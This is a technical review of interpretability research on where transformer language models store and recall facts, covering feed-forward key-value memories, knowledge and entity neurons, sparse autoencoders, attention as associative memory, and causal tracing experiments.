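The patterns changed with depth. In blocks 1 to 9, most were shallow, such as a shared last word. One key in the first block responded to fragments ending in "substitutes". From block 10 on, more of the patterns concerned meaning. A key in block 13 responded to time ranges, and one in block 16 to descriptions of television shows. A further test on 1,600 keys supported this, since removing the last word of a fragment changed the coefficient less in the upper blocks than in the lower ones.

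To read the stored values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output embeddings, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the key's best-matching fragment. This almost never happened in blocks 1 to 10, but the rate rose from block 11, reaching 3.5%.

That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but the top word was still wrong for more than 96% of neurons. The test is harsh for keys that detect a topic, since many different words can follow a remark about television. It is also doubtful in the lower blocks, where the output embeddings may be the wrong way to read a vector that later layers will process further. Some neurons fit the proposal very well. One had "part" as its top word, and 92% of its 50 best-matching fragments continued with "part", as in "owing in large part".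 Another had "line" as its top word, which came next in 84% of its fragments, as in "ship of the line".

A single memory rarely determines what the whole layer predicts. On 4,000 text fragments that the model had not trained on, 10 to 50% of the neurons in a block (roughly 400 to 2,000) were active. Geva and colleagues compared the top word of the layer's summed output with the top word of every stored value in the layer. In every block, the output's top word matched none of the values' top words for at least 68% of the fragments. When there was a match, the word was often very common, such as "the" or "of", or the fragment was shorter than five words. They suggest that the model may store very common patterns in single neurons and combine neurons to produce the rest.

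Blending also happens between layers. The top word in the residual stream usually stayed the same after a feed-forward layer added its output. When it changed, it seldom became the layer's own top word. More often it became a compromise that neither the residual stream nor the layer would have produced alone. So the 2021 evidence supports a memory with readable entries, but one that returns blends of them rather than looking up a single stored answer.

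### Stored values that promote related words

The low match rate raised the question of whether stored values represent something broader than the next word. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked at the 30 highest-scoring words for each stored value, instead of only the top one, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*.

Their reasoning starts from the softmax. If neuron i has coefficient mᵢ and u_w is the output embedding of word w, then adding mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by

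exp(mᵢ (u_w · vᵢ))

The inner brackets contain a fixed score for each word, which we can read from the model's weights without running it. The coefficient only determines how strongly the neuron applies those scores. For example, if a stored value gives "coffee" a score of 0.5 and the coefficient is 2, the neuron multiplies the weight of "coffee" by e, or about 2.7.

Many of the word lists had an obvious theme. One stored value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another favoured "which", "whose", "whom" and "where". Annotators searched for themes shared by at least four of the 30 words, in 120 stored values from the smallest GPT-2 and 160 from the Wikipedia model. They did the same for random vectors with a similar spread of entries:

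| Share of top words that fit a theme | Stored values | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

The random vectors are an important control because people can find themes in almost any list of words. Top words from the stored values fitted a theme more than twice as often as those from the random vectors, and unlike the next-word match, the themes appeared at every depth. Almost two thirds of the top words in GPT-2 fitted no theme. Geva and colleagues think the true share that fits a theme is higher, since annotators saw pieces of words without context and may have missed themes that require specialised knowledge.

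They also examined how the ten strongest neurons in a layer change the leading candidate. In a larger GPT-2 with 24 blocks, the results suggested that feed-forward layers work mostly by promoting words, rather than by vetoing the current favourite as the 2021 paper had suggested they might. A few neurons strongly promoted the words that rose to the top and stayed there, with a highest score of 8.5 on average. Words that lost the top place had a mean score close to zero, so they mostly fell because other words overtook them. In the last few blocks, however, some neurons strongly suppressed the leading word.

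If stored values promote concepts, turning some of them up should change what the model writes. Geva and colleagues picked ten stored values in GPT-2 whose top words included words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. Picking the values took less than five minutes. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. Turning up the values made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten values selected with an automatic toxicity grader helped much less.

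This confirms that the word lists predict what happens when someone increases a stored value's coefficient. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses these neurons, because the researchers fixed the coefficient at a high level, 3, for every prompt.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, rather than word themes. They used BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Their version had 12 blocks with 3,072 neurons each.

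"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up how much each step increased the probability of the right answer. It repeated this for about nine phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, because a neuron for the fact should matter in every phrasing, while a neuron for grammar or a particular word should matter only in some. Across 27,738 facts, it found an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top blocks. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and two facts of different types shared almost none.

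Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen only because they were highly active, either intervention changed the probability by less than 2%.

Suppressing the selected neurons was almost certain to lower the probability of the correct answer, because Dai and colleagues chose them using a score that, with enough steps, equals the probability lost when a neuron alone is set to zero. The size of the drop is more informative. Suppressing four neurons out of nearly 37,000 has a large effect, but about 71% of the original probability remains.

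Better evidence comes from text that was not used to select the neurons. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web and masked the answer in those that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on these sentences, compared with 0.02 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. The Dublin neurons activated most strongly on sentences that called Dublin the capital, and most weakly on sentences that mentioned Dublin and Ireland in some other connection.

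They then edited the memories directly. To change an answer, they subtracted the old answer's embedding from the stored values of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, whereas the same edit to random neurons never succeeded. To erase a type of fact, they set 20 stored values to zero. For places of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and raised it by only 1% on other types of fact. The success rate is modest, but the stored values probably have something to do with the answers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether the neurons hold facts or only patterns of wording that go with them.

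### Entity cells

BERT is small and old, and it doesn't generate text the way current models do. More recent evidence concerns neurons for people and places instead of single facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", neurons that fire consistently when the prompt mentions a particular entity. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron in the brain that responds to only one person.

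They took 200 well-known entities and wrote prompts about different attributes of each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". For each entity, they looked for the neuron whose activation at the last token of the name was unusually strong and stable across prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 28 blocks, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six blocks, even though the search did not favour early blocks.

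Two interventions on single neurons changed the model's answers about an entity. In one, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, on a scale that compares it with recall for unfamiliar names, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, a test of this kind substantially reduced recall for the matching entity without causing a general breakdown. Multiplying by −3 makes the layer write the opposite of the stored value, which is a larger change than removing the neuron's contribution. The result therefore shows how much influence the neuron can have, but not that the model would forget Obama without it.

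The other intervention supplied an entity that the prompt didn't name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", Yona and colleagues replaced the vector at X with an average over many entities and then switched on one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. They counted a question as answered correctly if the first token of the correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens. With the right neuron switched on, the model succeeded on 63% of the questions. With no neuron or another entity's neuron switched on, it succeeded on 2%. The 63% is probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose the best of nine neuron strengths for each entity.

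These neurons also seem to respond to more than spelling. The Obama neuron remained the top one for most misspellings and variants of the name, and the Paris neuron for the city's name in several scripts. But in the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at that word. Some entity cells may therefore detect a word in any of its forms rather than a particular person or place.

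The bigger limitation is that the results depend heavily on the model:

| Model | Entities (of 200) whose neuron passed the suppression test | Of these, entities whose facts the model recovered after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The injections counted in this table could use up to five neurons per entity, but in Qwen2.5-7B one neuron was enough for 74 of the 75. Yona and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain the differences between models. Another possibility is that other models spread the same information over more neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss.

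Where entity cells exist, they change the memory view. The neuron for Obama writes a vector that identifies him, and later layers use this vector to answer questions about his wife, birthplace or party. The neuron itself doesn't have to promote "Michelle" or any other answer. Recall would then take at least two steps, in which early blocks recognize the entity and later ones retrieve the particular fact. Causal tracing experiments can examine this sequence more directly.

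### Neurons with several meanings

The most common objection to the memory view is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Each neuron can write in only one direction, so one that fires for both legal documents and recipes writes the same vector for both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a neuron stores one association.

The evidence for the memory view partly supports this objection. The 160 stored keys from the Wikipedia model averaged 3.6 patterns each, and *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists this figure among the observations that made researchers take the problem seriously. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examined a neuron that earlier work had labelled with a single meaning and found that it responded to several distinct concepts.

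Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x from a small number of parts:

x̂ = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Each entry after the ReLU is a feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the vector that feature contributes. The autoencoder usually has many more features than x has entries. Training penalises it for reproducing x inaccurately and for using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then have one meaning, even where each neuron has several.

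This formula has the same form as an ordinary feed-forward layer. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore put the neurons of five models through the tests that researchers had designed for sparse autoencoders. As a baseline, they included neurons from models with random weights. These are some of the results for a middle layer in two of the models:

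| Test (higher is better) | Model | Autoencoder features | Neurons | Neurons, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a verbal description | Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Detecting a known concept from a few units | Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Separating correlated concepts, such as gender and profession | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
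| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the first two tests, neurons did almost as well as the autoencoder features. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons for each token, the gap on the first test almost disappeared. Neurons were also less likely to split a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, across several units. Because neurons are the layer's own units, they reproduce its output exactly, whereas the autoencoders captured only 60 to 70% of the variation in that output.

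The comparison favors neurons less than its title suggests. Random networks scored nearly as well on the first two tests, so those tests don't distinguish well between a real memory and none. The third test is closest to the objection. The autoencoders did about four times better on it, though Ye and colleagues warn that its scores are unstable.

They also had a member of their team judge 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B without knowing which was which. The annotator found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons and 15 of the features. The 2021 annotators found a pattern for every key, but they needed it to appear in only three of 25 texts. Most neurons and most autoencoder features have no clear single meaning by the newer, stricter standard. The objection is therefore a weaker argument for replacing neurons with autoencoder features than it seemed, but it remains a problem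 for anyone who wants to read a model's memory one entry at a time.

Another test is to count how many units are needed to account for a behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced nearly all of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, with every other neuron held at its average. Sparse autoencoders needed a similar number of features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons measured the entries of the layer's output vector instead of the activations of its neurons. This alone made the circuits about a hundred times larger. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours individually meaningful neurons during training but not individually meaningful output entries.

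Defenders of the memory view can also drop the idea that each neuron stores one memory. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) assigns different concepts to different ranges of a single neuron's activation. Intervening only within one concept's range did less damage to other abilities than switching off the whole neuron. Alternatively, a memory may belong to a small group of neurons that fire together, which fits the early finding that a layer's output is a blend of memories.

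Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B, using ten million prompts and no prior list of behaviours. One group consists of six neurons, each in a different block, which promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". When they removed this group, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". They also tried removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those six blocks, keeping only the group and four neurons that rank among the most influential in their layers on more than 20% of prompts. The predictions after "an" hardly changed.

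Removing any one of the six made almost no difference either, because the others compensated. Testing neurons one at a time could therefore lead researchers to conclude that none of the six matters. This is a reason to be careful with negative results, including the weak entity cells in Llama and Mistral.

Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most predictions remain unexplained, though the search covered only the last position of each prompt and may have missed many groups. When a language model sorted the groups by function, the largest class (42%) completed common phrases such as "each other", the kind of memory that the 2021 paper found in single neurons. Retrieval and computation together made up less than 4%, including groups for addition, which may calculate the answer rather than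 look it up. One group of seven neurons helps the model repeat a file name from earlier in the prompt, which is a job for attention heads in the copying view.

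## The view that both layers are the same kind of memory

A third view treats both attention and feed-forward layers as associative memories, which return a stored output vector when given a matching input vector. On this view, copying from the prompt and recalling from training differ only in degree. This makes it less surprising that some feed-forward neurons help to repeat a file name and that attention-only models can finish the word "Knesset", both of which fit poorly with a strict division of labour between the layers.

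In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that attention and feed-forward layers differ mainly in how long their memory lasts. Attention builds its memory from the prompt and discards it afterwards, while a feed-forward layer's memory stays fixed after training.

### The two formulas side by side

An attention head at position i and a feed-forward layer with input x compute

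headᵢ = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head) W_O vⱼ

feed-forward(x) = Σₙ f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are attention keys and values, and kₙ and vₙ are stored keys and values. Both formulas compare an input with a set of keys, turn each match into a weight, and take the weighted sum of the values.

| | Attention head | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the keys and values | The prompt | Training |
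| Number of entries | One per token so far | One per neuron |
| Weights | Positive, adding up to one | No fixed total, often zero |

The combined matrices W_QK and W_OV make the attention formula look more like the feed-forward formula. For a given prompt, an attention head works like a feed-forward layer with one neuron per token. The neuron for token j has input weights W_QK xⱼ (apart from the scaling by √d_head) and output weights W_OV xⱼ.

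Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, based their design on this reading. They replaced the softmax with a ReLU and let the model learn to mix entries across positions. Their models outperformed ordinary attention with the same number of parameters. The comparison doesn't show which change helped, but they also note that attention with a normalised ReLU often matches softmax attention, so attention may not need weights that add up to one.

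The softmax does make retrieval more precise. When a layer looks up one entry, the other entries partly match too and add noise. Zhong and colleagues calculated that, for N random keys of d numbers each, the ratio of noise to signal (in squared length) is about N / 2d with a ReLU and N / exp(2√d − 2) with the exponential inside a softmax. For 1,000 keys of 64 numbers each, this gives 7.8 for the ReLU and 0.0008 for the exponential. Feed-forward layers have longer keys, which lowers the ratio, but the 3,072 neurons in a block of the smallest GPT-2 would still give a ratio of 2 if their keys were random.

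Zhong and colleagues suggest that this imprecision may be useful, because it lets a feed-forward layer store unrelated facts in the same neurons. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic replaced the ReLU with a more selective function. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the model did worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. This result fits the hypothesis, but a single experiment is weak evidence.

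### Feed-forward layers rewritten as attention

The idea appeared in one version of the original 2017 Transformer paper, which had an appendix describing feed-forward layers as attention over parameters (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022, *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*).

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, built a model on this basis. They removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention head a set of "persistent vectors", which are keys and values learned in training that stay the same for every prompt. The head adds these to the keys and values it computes from the prompt, and a single softmax covers both. The number of parameters stays the same if each head has as many persistent key–value pairs as the removed feed-forward layer had neurons.

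The merged model did about as well as ordinary Transformers on text from Wikipedia:

| Test (lower is better) | Merged model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small models, bits per character | 1.01 (39 million parameters) | 1.02 (39 million) |
| enwik8, large models, bits per character | 0.98 (114 million) | 0.98 (209 million) |
| text8, small models, bits per character | 1.11 (38 million) | 1.11 (38 million) |
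| text8, large models, bits per character | 1.08 (114 million) | 1.07 (209 million) |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 20.6 (133 million) | 24.0 (151 million) |

In the first four rows, both models could learn how far back each head attends. The Transformer in the last row lacked this feature, so the merged layer may not account for all of that gap.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues then tested variants of the large model on text8. Without persistent vectors it performed poorly, even though its attention matrices still had 38 million parameters. One softmax over both the prompt entries and the persistent vectors worked better than a separate softmax for each. Reserving half the heads for the prompt and half for persistent vectors also worked badly, which suggests that strictly separating the two hurts performance. However, that version had fewer usable parameters, so the comparison is not quite fair.

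### How an attention head can store a fact

Ordinary attention can hold facts without any persistent vectors, because the OV matrix is itself an associative memory. Let n and e be the vectors for "Space Needle" and "Eiffel Tower", and let s and p be output vectors that favour "Seattle" and "Paris". All four have length 1. Now suppose that training produces

W_OV = s nᵀ + p eᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a full d × d matrix made from one output vector and one input vector. When the head attends to the Space Needle, it writes

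W_OV n = s (n · n) + p (e · n) = s + (e · n) p

If n and e are at right angles, the result is exactly s. If their dot product is 0.1, the head writes s + 0.1p, which still strongly favours Seattle. Each further fact adds a little more interference, and the memory is full when the interference outweighs the right answer.

Copying is a special case of this storage. A copying head has a matrix of the same form, but it pairs the input vector for each token it can copy, such as "Sally", with the output vector for the same token. A head that repeats names and a head that supplies a landmark's city differ only in which pairs they hold, which is the main reason to think of copying and storing as points on a scale.

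Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Birth of a Transformer* that training can produce such matrices. If the embeddings stay fixed, gradient descent on a single matrix between them yields the matrix's starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products, one for each pair of input and output tokens.

Their experiments suggest that the QK circuit can also hold learned associations. They trained two-layer models on sequences in which certain "trigger" tokens were always followed by a token specific to that sequence. When the triggers were the same throughout training, the induction head responded mainly to them. When the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated token. So a head may store even the general rule "find the same token earlier" one token at a time.

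### Trading attention storage against feed-forward storage

Most facts depend on two things, such as the landmark and what the question asks about it. Given the sum of two vectors, a single matrix returns the sum of the outputs it gives for each vector alone, so, as Bietti and colleagues note, it cannot produce an output specific to the pair.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that attention can get around this. In their task, a prompt contains one subject, such as "Space Needle", and one relation, such as "city", among irrelevant tokens. A one-block model must give the right answer. With S subjects and R relations, there are SR facts to store.

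In the attention-only solution, the heads first pick out the subject and the relation. Their OV matrices turn "Space Needle" into the sum of everything the model has stored about it, such as "Seattle" and "1962", and turn "city" into the sum of all the cities in the data. "Seattle" is the only answer in both sums, so it gets a score of about 2, and every other answer gets about 1 or 0.

The other solution uses attention only for copying. The heads copy the subject and relation vectors to the last position, and the nonlinear feed-forward layer maps their sum directly to "Seattle".

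Let H be the number of heads, m the number of neurons, and D the largest number of possible answers to any relation. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the main conditions for perfect accuracy are

attention only: H d_head ≥ S + R and d ≥ max(R, D)

with a feed-forward layer: H d_head ≥ S + R and m d ≥ SR

Both solutions need attention large enough to find the subject and relation. If R is at least as large as D, both can store a number of facts roughly proportional to their number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues proved that no model can do much better.

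The two kinds of layer look less interchangeable when each relation has many possible answers. With 1,000 landmarks, 10 relations and up to 500 answers per relation, there are 10,000 facts to store. The attention-only condition then requires H d_head × d to be about 505,000, while the feed-forward condition requires m × d to be only about 10,000. The theorem gives sizes that are sufficient, so a more efficient attention-only solution might need less. But the proof doesn't show that attention is an equally good place for every kind of fact.

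Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes and found that the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameters. For one set of 1,024 facts, a model could have a large attention layer and a small feed-forward layer, or the reverse, and still answer almost perfectly. Attention could not shrink below the size it needed to find the subject and relation. These experiments had 32 relations with 8 possible answers each, the case in which the theorem is most favorable to attention.

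The models were tiny, and Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger ones store facts this way. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) studies a more realistic case, in which attention gives the feed-forward layer a noisy version of the stored key. It proves that the layer keeps its near-optimal capacity as long as the noise is limited.

### A trained layer as attention over its training data

So far the keys and values have come from either the prompt or the weights. Irie and colleagues traced the weights back to the training examples that produced them. Each step of gradient descent adds an outer product to a layer's matrix, made from the layer's input xₜ and an error signal eₜ, the correction to its output. After training,

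W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ

and the output for a new input x is

W x = W₀ x + Σₜ (xₜ · x) eₜ

The sum is attention without a softmax. The new input is the query, the training inputs are the keys, and the error signals are the values. Mathematicians have known this "dual form" since the 1960s, but Irie and colleagues were the first to use it to study deep networks.

They recorded all 384,000 inputs to each layer while training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For each test image, they added up the weights on the training examples of each digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the correct digit had the largest total in the last layer 85% of the time. When the network was wrong, its mistaken answer had the largest total 60% of the time, and the true digit only 21% of the time.

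They also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, which lowered its accuracy on digits from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, every digit is still in the sum, but the entries for clothing interfere with them. In one case the network classified a clear "1" as a "3". Dresses had the label "3" in the clothing data, and they had received the most weight in the last layer.

The method requires a record of every training input, so nobody can apply it to a finished model. It also ignores the error signals, which determine what each example contributes. It applies to any linear layer, including the matrices that compute attention keys and values. An attention head therefore retrieves from its training data and then from the prompt, so the dual form gives no reason to single out feed-forward layers as where learned knowledge is stored.

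*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training as a form of in-context learning in which the context is the entire training set. On this account, the two layers differ in how often their memories change. Attention updates with every token, while feed-forward layers never update after training. The paper also presents a model called Hope, whose feed-forward memories update at several rates in between, so that the contrast between the prompt and learned knowledge is one of degree.

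### One attribution method for both layers

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, used the shared form to trace a prediction back to the prompt. They first measure how much each head and feed-forward layer adds to the predicted token's score. They split each component's credit among its entries, which are positions for a head and neurons for a feed-forward layer. They then pass the credit to the earlier components that made those entries match, and repeat this until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

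They tested it on the sentences about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues had studied. In the smallest GPT-2, the best of six versions gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 of 100 prompts. It also recovered three known connections between groups of heads. In the Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correct name came first on every prompt.

The comparison between versions also shows a difference between the layers. A head's queries, attention keys and attention values all depend on the prompt, while in a feed-forward layer only the input does. Versions that followed all three routes into a head ranked the correct name first on at least 98% of prompts, ignoring the marker at the start of the text. Versions that followed only the attention keys did so on at most 58%. Chen and colleagues tested only this task, for which researchers already knew the circuit,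 so the shared form is convenient for bookkeeping but has not yet led to new discoveries.

### Why a shared form doesn't settle which layer a model uses

Geva and colleagues responded that the persistent-vector method works in practice but reveals little about feed-forward layers in a standard Transformer. The same objection applies to the theorem on trading storage. Both results show what a model could do, but training may still favour one arrangement.

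Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested this in models with one attention layer and one feed-forward network. They trained each model to memorise a set of random 100-bit sequences, then trained it on a new set until it forgot the first. When they restored the feed-forward weights from before the switch and kept the new attention weights, the model again predicted the old sequences better than chance. The attention weights had been trained on other data for half of the run, so much of what was specific to the old sequences must have been in the feed-forward weights.

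Attention supplied a reusable description of the input. A simple classifier could identify which of 1,000 new sequences the model was reading more than 80% of the time from the attention output, but less than 50% of the time from the feed-forward output. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention conveys which sequence it is and the feed-forward network stores how it continues. This is close to the usual account of what each layer does, although random bits are very different from facts, and the swap doesn't show that attention stored nothing.

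### What the three views predict

The table takes each view in its strong form, where the predictions differ most.

| Point in dispute | Copying view | Memory view | Same-kind view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the link between the Space Needle and Seattle is | Outside the attention heads, which only carry information | In feed-forward layers | In either kind of layer, or in both |
| Effect of editing that fact in a feed-forward layer | No prediction | The fact changes wherever the model uses it | Part of the old fact may survive in attention |
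| How a model learns from its prompt | Heads match earlier text and copy what followed | No prediction | Attention builds a temporary memory, and feed-forward layers may help to use it |
| What a feed-forward layer does | No prediction | It looks up learned associations | It blends many partial matches, so looking up and computing may be hard to separate |
| What happens when the prompt contradicts learned knowledge | Heads promote the prompt's answer | Feed-forward layers promote the learned answer | Either kind of layer can promote either answer |
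| Where training puts a new fact | No prediction | In feed-forward layers | Wherever there is capacity and training can reach it |
| Effect of training without feed-forward layers | Copying survives | The model loses most of its learned knowledge | Large enough attention layers take over the storage |

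## Where a fact is recalled: evidence from tracing and blocking

The three views differ on where a model links the Space Needle to Seattle. To find out, researchers interfere with the model's computation on prompts it completes correctly. Some damage the input and then restore one activation at a time, while others keep the input intact and block one route through the model at a time.

### Tracing a fact by restoring activations

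Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 blocks. They ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The rest of the prompt still asks for a city, but the model has lost most of the information about which landmark it names.
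3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back in its place. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

Let P(o) be the probability of the right answer o in the clean run, P*(o) its probability in the corrupted run, and P*ₕ(o) its probability when the activation h is restored. Then

total effect = P(o) − P*(o)

indirect effect of h = P*ₕ(o) − P*(o)

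*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines whether such traces reveal the best layer to edit, and includes a trace of the Space Needle prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. An activation that raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 would have an indirect effect of 0.499.

Most facts give a weaker signal. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Meng and colleagues found two places where restoring a single residual stream vector raised this probability a lot. One was the last token of the prompt, in the final blocks, as expected, since the model makes its prediction from that vector. The other was the last token of the subject, about a third of the way through the model, where restoring one vector raised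 the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

They then restored the outputs of the two kinds of layer separately. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, while attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention outputs mattered more, recovering about 8 points.

These figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers of one kind at once. Restoring the output of a single layer had almost no effect, so causal tracing points to a range of layers rather than to one. Meng and colleagues concluded that the decisive information builds up over several blocks.

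A large indirect effect doesn't prove that a layer looked up the fact. The restored activation might only carry the landmark's identity to later layers. Meng and colleagues therefore added a severing test, in which they restored a residual stream vector at the last subject token but froze the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest blocks then lost their effect, so that effect must have depended on later feed-forward layers processing them. Vectors from higher blocks kept most of their effect, presumably because they already contained what the feed-forward layers had added. When they froze the attention outputs instead, this pattern did not appear.

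From this they proposed that, at the subject's position, feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a description of the subject and add what the model has learned about it, which fits the memory view. In their account, attention in later blocks then copies the result to the end of the prompt, as the copying view holds.

Some individual cases differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive feed-forward activity was at "Windows", not at the last word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" made little difference. In both cases the first word is enough to determine the answer, so the model may not need the rest of the name.

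### Three steps, found by blocking

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information travels. They used about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (an open-weight model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters).

Attention knockout prevents one position from attending to another. It sets the score from position r to position c to minus infinity in every head before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. It was applied to nine neighbouring blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information stopped in one block could otherwise get through in the next.

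Stopping the last position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the greatest effect in the middle and upper blocks. Stopping the last position from attending to the other words, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier blocks. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

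To see what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". None of these words is in the prompt, so the model must have added them from what it learned in training.

They measured this enrichment as the share of the top 50 tokens that were uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, the share rose to nearly 50% in the upper blocks, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL, before any layer has acted. Setting ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero at this position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

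This is good evidence that early feed-forward layers supply most of what the model associates with a subject. It is weaker evidence about facts, because the measure counts any associated word. For example, the list for Iron Man also included "2" and "3", presumably from the film sequels.

The enriched vector doesn't yet single out an answer. When attention later produced the right answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. A later step still has to select "Seattle" from everything the model associates with the Space Needle.

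Geva and colleagues traced this last step to attention. They converted each attention layer's output at the last position into vocabulary scores and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, and of at least one feed-forward layer for 31.3%. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. It also fell, by up to half, when they gave the attention layers the subject's vector from an earlier block, so the heads depend on the enrichment.

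For the Space Needle prompt, the three steps would be:

1. At "Needle", early feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about the landmark.
2. At "of", attention brings in the information that the prompt asks for a city.
3. Later attention heads read the vector at "Needle" and write "Seattle" at "of".

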